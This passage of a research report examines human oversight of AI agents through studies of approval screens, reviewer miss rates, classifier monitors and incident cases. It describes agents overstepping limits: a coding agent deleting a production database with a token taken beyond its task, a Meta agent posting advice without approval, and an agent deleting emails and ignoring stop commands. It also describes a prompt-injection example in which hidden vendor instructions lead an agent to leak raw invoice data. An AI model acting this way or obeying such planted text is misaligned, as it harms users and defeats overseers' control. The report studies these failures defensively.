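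In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people for evaluation. Three quarters of the teams use no formal benchmark and instead rely on expert feedback or compare two versions of the agent with real users. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Some release an agent to their own staff first, because mistakes do less harm there and colleagues are available to check its work. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, nobody needs an immediate answer from the agent, which leaves time for review. Some agents process requests in hourly or overnight batches.

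A ten-step limit doesn't guarantee that the person catches an error in time. The invoice run has only five steps, so it would count among the 68% even if an accountant looked at each run only after it had finished. By then, the wrong currency would already be recorded in the ledger and emailed to the supplier. Similarly, a team could count among the 74% that rely on human evaluation by reading a sample of outputs each week. Pan and colleagues found respondents through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

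Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day.

These developers oversaw their agents in four ways. They set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it while it ran, and reviewed the result. The first two can prevent faults, whereas monitoring only lets developers respond to them.

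They also took shortcuts. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites another shortcut from the same interviews, treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Both shortcuts save time and probably work on most days, but they miss silent failures. In the invoice run, "match found" is a passed test of this kind.

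Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to struggle more. That is plausible, but they can't test it with their sample, and interviews can't show how often a shortcut lets a fault through.

People can also gradually lose the habit of checking an AI's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running an experiment. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to do a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third went back to checking after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Some chose to check less when little was at stake, which is sensible, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

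### What usage records show

Records of real sessions don't depend on people's memory of their own habits. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code (the company's coding agent) and the agents customers build on its models.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch, then step in when something goes wrong.

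The records fit that account but don't establish it. The two averages don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway. Not every interruption catches a fault, either. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

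Agents may become harder to supervise as their runs get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

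These figures have several limits:

- They cover one provider's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.
- Claude assigned the labels. In manual checks, it sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound on what the calls themselves show. On the other hand, Anthropic can't observe a customer's staff reviewing the work later.
- Anthropic couldn't link the calls into runs, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls counts for more than one that makes five.
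- Some of the calls were probably tests, not real work.

The risk of an irreversible action is higher over a whole run than the 0.8% for a single call. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls would take 0.8 irreversible actions on average. In the invoice workflow, two steps in five are hard to undo. Humans were also less involved in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%), although a fault in a complex task can probably affect more later steps.

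Vendors have begun to let models handle routine approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use a separate agent to approve or deny actions that would leave its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's reviewer is a small model that checks an action against the user's request and can open files to find out what a command would do. If it blocks the action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which can often find a safer way without asking the user.

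Cursor reports that this reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 4% leaves out actions that fixed rules or the sandbox have already dealt with, and the 7% counts chats instead of actions. Gomes and McPeak also don't report how many harmful actions got through. Without that figure, a low interruption rate doesn't show that the reviewer catches harmful actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would have a rate of zero.

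### Approving an action from what the screen shows

Since NIST's workshops, several groups have run experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the invoice run. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't find the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

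Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests of this kind, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
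| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen displayed the user's restriction above the file's history. It also displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with a link to the evidence, but didn't label the request a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval was 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

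The invoice company could afford the extra reading time. If it required approval for 4,000 payments and emails a month, reviewers would need about 37 hours with the last screen and about 18 with the short description. At 50 dollars an hour, the difference is roughly 940 dollars, far less than one overpayment of 13,440. Refusing sound requests could cost more. If reviewers refused 14% of them, as the volunteers did with the last screen, they would hold up more than 550 sound payments and emails a month. But the volunteers had reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Accountants who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer sound ones and miss more bad ones.

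The last screen also depends on software that works out the consequence correctly. When Hossain and colleagues tested that software without people, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the reviewer would get no such help with the rest.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise agents better if they set rules in advance. In this preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

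| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved or refused every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model in the second group correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. The rules did worse because participants rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

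Some of these approvals were reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group allowed and many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action let through 32% of the unrequested actions instead of 40%. The comparison with the rules group is also weakened because Yan assigned some later participants only to that group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group's result still held against approval of every action, but not against the model's screening.

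People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which may be enough time to judge a public post but not to compare a payment with the original invoice.

### Reading traces and checking finished work

People still missed many errors when they had several minutes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's plan, actions and screenshots. All participants in the first two studies worked at a large technology company.

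In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

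The second study gave people finished answers, two-thirds of them wrong, and asked whether they were correct. Each person used three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviews took 6.5 minutes on average with the flowchart or the text and 8.7 minutes with the list, including time spent thinking aloud. The tasks differed between summaries, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

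People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer of the invoice run could say the same, since its five steps are the right ones in the right order.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the list and tested it in the third study. Compared with the old interface, people found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the answer when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise. Still, a company that chose a review screen based on speed or reviewers' confidence could end up with one that makes reviewers' mistakes harder to notice.

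Dissanayake and colleagues found the same overconfidence among programmers. In their experiment, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two contained a fault that the automated checks caught, and two contained a fault that they missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they left it in. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have helped.

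Programming skill mattered more than experience with agent tools, which had no measurable effect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. This suggests choosing invoice reviewers who know accounting, even if they have seldom used an agent.

Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first solutions had performed. Both this feedback and practice may have contributed to the improvement.

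A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, planting one fault a month would do little to keep reviewers alert, although it could still help measure what they miss.

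Typing activity was a poor sign of careful review. Participants who fixed a silent fault spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule the agent. These measures can help identify a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds, but a reviewer who takes a long time may simply be away from the screen.

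### When faults are rare

Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, commissioned the largest experiment. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would replace most permission prompts for many users. To support the change, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

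Each of 1,053 testers received one dangerous command during a session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because each tester received only one dangerous command, the decline compares different people at different points, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

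The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment where losing a file would not matter to them. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of those it should have blocked.

Even so, human reviewers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 instead of 937. Asking a person to confirm the classifier's decision could even reduce protection. If the classifier flagged 89% of bad actions but people made the final decision and approved 46% of those, as in Yan's second group, only about 48% would be stopped. The loss might be smaller for dangerous commands, since the actions in Yan's study were much milder, but the calculation shows why the right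 to overrule a monitor needs limits.

Detection was lowest in the experiment where faults were rarest.

| What people reviewed | Share that was faulty | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's finished answers | 2 in 3 | 39% to 65% |
| Requests for approval | 1 in 2 | 45% to 76% |
| Every action in a simulated day | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| An agent's code | 1 in 3 silent, 1 in 3 visible | 39% of the silent faults |
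| Commands during a coding session | 1 command per session | 14% |

These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity caused the low figure, but older research on automation gives reasons to expect that it would. Mitchell and colleagues review several relevant effects. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they monitor a system less closely when it usually works (complacency). People who mostly watch also lose track of what the system is doing, which leaves them badly prepared to take over.

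A related problem is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding properly to alarms because so many are false. They get into the habit of dismissing alarms, much as people get into the habit of approving permission prompts. Both habits are hard to break because they are nearly always right. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a reviewer who dismissed every alert from the sensitive monitor described earlier would be right more than 95% of the time. The experiments here tested approvals and finished work, not a long queue of mostly false alerts about agents, so the effect of alarm fatigue on people reviewing such a queue remains an inference.

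People often cite burnout among security analysts as evidence on this point. The usual figure of 71% appears to come from a 2022 survey by Tines, a company that sells automation to security teams. The figure is based on how analysts said they felt, so it doesn't show how many real alerts they missed.

### Approving every action or stepping in when needed

The evidence bears on a dispute over whether oversight should require a person to approve each action, or only to watch the agent act and be able to intervene.

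In its February report, Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action. It expects such a rule to create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", because experienced users move towards watching and intervening. It recommends that regulators focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. The 13.6% from the later experiment strengthens the case against compulsory approval. Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

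A good reply is that people who fail at hundreds of routine prompts may still handle a few important ones well. Anthropic's own figures suggest this, since users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. Being able to interrupt an agent also helps little once a payment has left the bank. And Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from software, which is unusually easy to test before release, as the report acknowledges.

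Anthropic accepts part of this reply in practice, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Willison, a software developer who responded to the August announcement, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries most about hidden instructions in material the agent reads, where an attacker can keep trying until something works.

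Mitchell and colleagues argue that, under both arrangements, using agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. As an agent does more of the work, people practise less and understand less of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, while its user is trying to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models that bad actions are acceptable.

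They want developers to add pauses at carefully chosen points, rather than have people approve everything, and to help users understand the task again. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving a share of decisions for people.

The main weakness of their case is that much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from writing and learning with chatbots, or from people's own accounts. Direct evidence about agents is mixed. More experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often, which would be unexpected if they had simply stopped paying attention. In Dissanayake's experiment, frequent users of agents fixed silent faults about as often as others did. Neither study followed the same people long enough to measure a loss of skill. A programmer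 who learned the work before using agents may keep those skills for years, while a beginner may never acquire them.

A person's skill would matter less if classifiers caught most faults and the rest were easy for people to recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, the remaining faults weren't easy to recognise, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Changing the form of oversight may not be enough by itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The form of oversight had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. This favours keeping bad actions from reaching people, and then giving reviewers better evidence about the few that still do.

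For the invoices, a reviewer should approve unusual or large payments, with the original page shown beside the proposed transfer. Reading each page and searching for an order don't need approval. If the fixed rule on currencies finds a mismatch, the reviewer should have to correct the record or enter a reason before releasing the payment. This would take a minute and make the reviewer look at the page, whereas someone in the habit of approving payments could release it with one click without checking.

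*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using planted flaws to test the automated monitors and the human reviewers together. It also proposes separately timing the intervals from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the repair. It estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If that share applied to runs, people at a company with 100,000 runs a day would review fewer than ten of them, and even a reviewer who never made a mistake could catch only the faults in those runs.

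## Incident reports: how faults spread in live systems and who noticed

After a live system fails, investigators use logs, emails and people's memories to work out where the fault entered. The most reliable accounts come from regulators, who can demand documents, and from operators that publish their own investigations. Few such accounts exist for AI agents, so this section also draws on failures of ordinary automation.

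Knight Capital, Amazon and Cloudflare each had a failure in which later steps relied on earlier ones and ran faster than people could check them. No agents were involved, but the same questions apply as for an agent: what failed first, what depended on it, what signal existed, who noticed, how long the failure took to stop, and what made the damage larger or smaller.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

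Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

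The failure began when a technician at Knight copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg was also broken, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code it used to detect when an order was complete and hadn't retested the function.

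When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's software had recorded the orders as complete, but that information never reached the router.

The warnings had begun an hour and a half earlier, at 8:01, when an internal system started sending staff what would total 97 emails naming the router and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that making them part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That is plausible, but the order doesn't include the number of similar emails the same people received on a normal day. If they received hundreds, the problem was closer to alarm fatigue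 than to carelessness.

Senior staff noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but going over it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

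By the end, Knight had about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted purchases and 3.15 billion of unwanted sales. If these built up at a steady rate, their combined total passed 2 million dollars in about a second. An automatic stop at 2 million might have interrupted ordinary trading, but one at 50 million would still have halted the router within about 20 seconds.

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers, which then began sending unwanted orders too. A rollback helps only if the earlier state was sound, and here it contained the fault. Hochstein worries about agents making an incident worse while trying to repair it, as Knight's human engineers did.

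The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and listed the controls Knight lacked. One was a check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. This kind of reconciliation would also catch a duplicate payment. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to quote prices in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

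### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, software in one of Amazon's data-centre regions could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses.

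One program wrote successive plans for these records, and three copies of a second program applied them. AWS ran three copies so the system would keep working if one failed. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked before starting that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its older one. The faster copy then ran a routine clean-up and deleted the older plan, which left the record empty.

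The check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the program acted on it. An agent workflow could fail in the same way if a reviewer approves a payment and someone changes the supplier's bank account before the payment goes out.

The automation couldn't repair the empty record. Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. But more than four fifths of the main outage came after that repair. It lasted until 2:20 p.m., and some customers' databases didn't recover until the next morning.

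Much of that time went to restoring EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software depends on DynamoDB to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes, so the leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but this took so long that the renewals timed out and went back in the queue, which kept the system overloaded. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers broke the cycle only at 4:14 a.m., when they limited incoming work and began restarting machines.

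New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Health checks in Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, failed on healthy servers whose settings hadn't arrived. The software took those servers out of service, then put them back when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which set off more automatic removals. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after customers began to get errors. Engineers turned off the automatic removals at 9:36.

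Hochstein argues that unexpected behaviour in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, citing the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Amazon's outage fits that argument, since both the DNS programs and the health checks were meant to keep services available. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A company whose monitor halts agents automatically would need a similar limit, or a burst of false alarms could halt all of them.

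During the outage, Amazon's support site switched to another region as planned. The site was designed to bypass its account-details component if that component returned an error, but the component returned invalid data instead, which caused the site to lock out legitimate customers. For almost three hours, they couldn't open a support case about the outage.

The damage had some limits. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from the affected region lagged.

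### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. On 18 November 2025, it had what it calls its worst outage since 2019, and it published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

After a change to database permissions took effect at 11:05 UTC, a query that listed the inputs for Cloudflare's bot detector began to return duplicate rows, because it didn't specify which database to search. Cloudflare sends a new version of the resulting file to its whole network every few minutes so that it can respond quickly to new bots, and the bad file spread the same way. The file exceeded the limit of 200 entries in the software that routes web traffic, and that software crashed.

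An automated test flagged the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' sites began to return errors, and a person started to investigate a minute later. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) also reports the first failures at about 11:30, based on outside measurements. But the team wasn't confident of the cause until 13:37, and took another 47 minutes to stop new copies of the file. The main repair came at 14:30, three hours after the alarm.

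Only part of the database had received the change, so each new version of the file could be good or bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. That outage and the intermittent errors led responders to suspect an attack. They first investigated a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashed software.

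At 13:05, before they had settled on a cause, engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the newest version of the traffic software.

The same file also affected an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. The software reported no errors, but customers' sites that were set to block bots would have turned away many real people.

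Cloudflare's debugging tools made the failure worse by attaching extra information to each error, which took enough processing power to slow responses. After the main repair, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour. Everything was back to normal at 17:06.

The file's size had previously been fixed, so a simple rule could have blocked the distribution of one that suddenly doubled. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. The stricter checks would suit agent workflows too.

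### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, the founder, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before he had his data back. His hosting company, Railway, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) added statements from both sides after the recovery.

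| Point | PocketOS | Railway | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | The agent found an access token and sent one command | The same | Both agree |
| The agent's reason | It met a mismatch in login details during routine work in a test environment and tried to fix it | It was trying to fix something unrelated | No published trace |
| Speed | Nine seconds | No figure | One party's account |
| The token's powers | All Railway tokens had full access | This one did, but narrower ones were available and hard to identify | Agreed for this token, disputed for the rest |
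| The backups | Deleted with the database | Made to look unavailable, with further copies stored off site | Railway restored the data |
| Recovery | Within 30 minutes of the chief executive stepping in | Within 30 minutes of reaching Crane | Both agree |

An access token is a string of characters that lets software log in without a password. Crane writes that PocketOS had created this one to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

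He also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked about its mistake will produce a plausible explanation, which may be correct but isn't a record of the run. A trace could at least show which files the agent opened and whether it checked what the storage volume contained.

By Crane's account, the agent gave two warning signs before the harm. It took a token from a file unrelated to its task, and it prepared a deletion that nobody had requested. A monitor that checks actions before they happen could have caught either. One that raised an alert afterwards could only have alerted Crane to a deletion he soon discovered anyway, since he contacted Railway within ten minutes. Companies can watch for the first sign by leaving a decoy token among their files. The decoy grants no access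 but triggers an alert when anyone tries to use it.

Railway's website already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the data at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for that interface. The delay gives people two days to notice a mistake like this one, which took nine seconds, and doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do.

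On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings because of the missing data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

The deletion was a single harmful action with many people depending on the result. No later step received a false record and passed it on, so a check between steps wouldn't have helped.

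### Meta, March 2026

The Meta case is less well documented because Meta hasn't published its own report. The Information broke the story after seeing an internal incident report. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

A Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who asked the question followed the agent's advice, which gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the exposure lasted nearly two hours and that Meta rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale.

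The advice was wrong, according to Futurism, but Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes. The agent's unauthorised act was to post the advice on a forum. The employee made the harmful change by following it, although the post was labelled as AI-generated. A monitor that watched only for changes the agent made to software or permissions would therefore have found nothing.

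This was a short cascade in which a person carried out one of the steps. It fits a definition based on dependent steps, but not OWASP's narrower wording. It is also uncertain how much of the harm the agent caused. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that, according to an employee, other security problems contributed to the severity.

None of these accounts covers who noticed the exposure or how. Srikumar uses the case to argue for real-time monitoring and writes that the data was exposed for two hours "before it was caught". But the two hours may include repair time, so they are only an upper limit on the detection delay.

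The Decoder also mentions two cases with even less detail. In February 2026, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, said an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails against her instructions and ignored her commands to stop. The case, which rests on her own account, is a reason to have a way of stopping an agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying a message. The other case was a 13-hour outage of an Amazon tool in December 2025. Code changes made with an agent contributed to it, but The Decoder gives it only one sentence, which isn't enough to tell whether a fault spread between steps or how large the agent's part was.

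Recognition can also take much longer than two hours. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### The cases compared

| Case | First fault | Earliest useful signal | Who or what noticed | Time to stop | Cascade? | Evidence |
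|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Code missing from one server | Emails, 89 minutes before the open | Senior staff, at the open | About 45 minutes | Yes, with most harm from repetition | Regulator's order, neither admitted nor denied |
| Amazon | Old DNS plan replaced a newer one | Failed connections, at once | Not stated for the first fault | 2 h 37 min for the first fault, 14 h 32 min for the main outage | Yes | Operator's report |
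| Cloudflare | Query returned duplicate rows | A file of unusual size | Automated test, 3 minutes after the first errors | 3 h 2 min for the main failure, 5 h 38 min in all | Yes | Operator's report and outside measurements |
| PocketOS | Agent sent an unrequested deletion | Token taken from an unrelated file | Founder, within 10 minutes | Over in 9 seconds, with data back in about two days | No, a single harmful action | Accounts from both parties |
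| Meta | Agent posted wrong advice without approval | The unapproved post | Not stated | Nearly two hours | Yes, through a person | Press reports, with the incident confirmed by Meta |

Faster detection alone would have prevented little damage in at least two of these cases. Cloudflare's automated test could hardly have been much quicker, and the PocketOS deletion was over before anyone could respond. Limits on what the software could do offered more protection. A trading cap that blocks orders, a rule on file size and a delay before deletion all work without a monitor having to identify what went wrong.

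That conclusion may not apply to less obvious faults such as the misread invoice, since the cases in the table became public partly because they were hard to miss.

### What incident reports leave out

If Railway had already applied its 48-hour delay everywhere, Crane could have reversed the deletion, and probably nobody would have written about it. Faults that somebody catches in time rarely lead to a public report. AWS commits to a public summary only when an event has broad and significant impact, so an outage of a single tool may not qualify. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the Meta case became public because a journalist saw an internal document. The number of public reports therefore depends on how much harm the faults do and who chooses to talk, as well as on how often agents fail.

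Investigators also reconstruct causes after they know the outcome. The 97 emails at Knight look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what "Power Peg" did that morning. The SEC's statement that a second check of the servers could have prevented the losses is convincing, but nobody can rerun the day to test it, as researchers can rerun an experiment in which they planted the fault.

Even careful accounts have gaps. Cloudflare gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time when failures began. It also says the file normally had about 60 entries and doubled in size, which would make about 120, yet the crash required more than 200. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that Amazon's summary did not explain why the outage took so long to resolve. The Register, a technology news site, blamed the departure of experienced staff, but Amazon made no such finding.

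The people who write these accounts often have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his post, and Abdelwahab's reply also promotes Railway's own tools for agents. In his post, Crane quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive but later complains that the chief executive hadn't responded publicly. Such slips are understandable in a crisis, but they are a reason to give more weight to the points both sides agree on.

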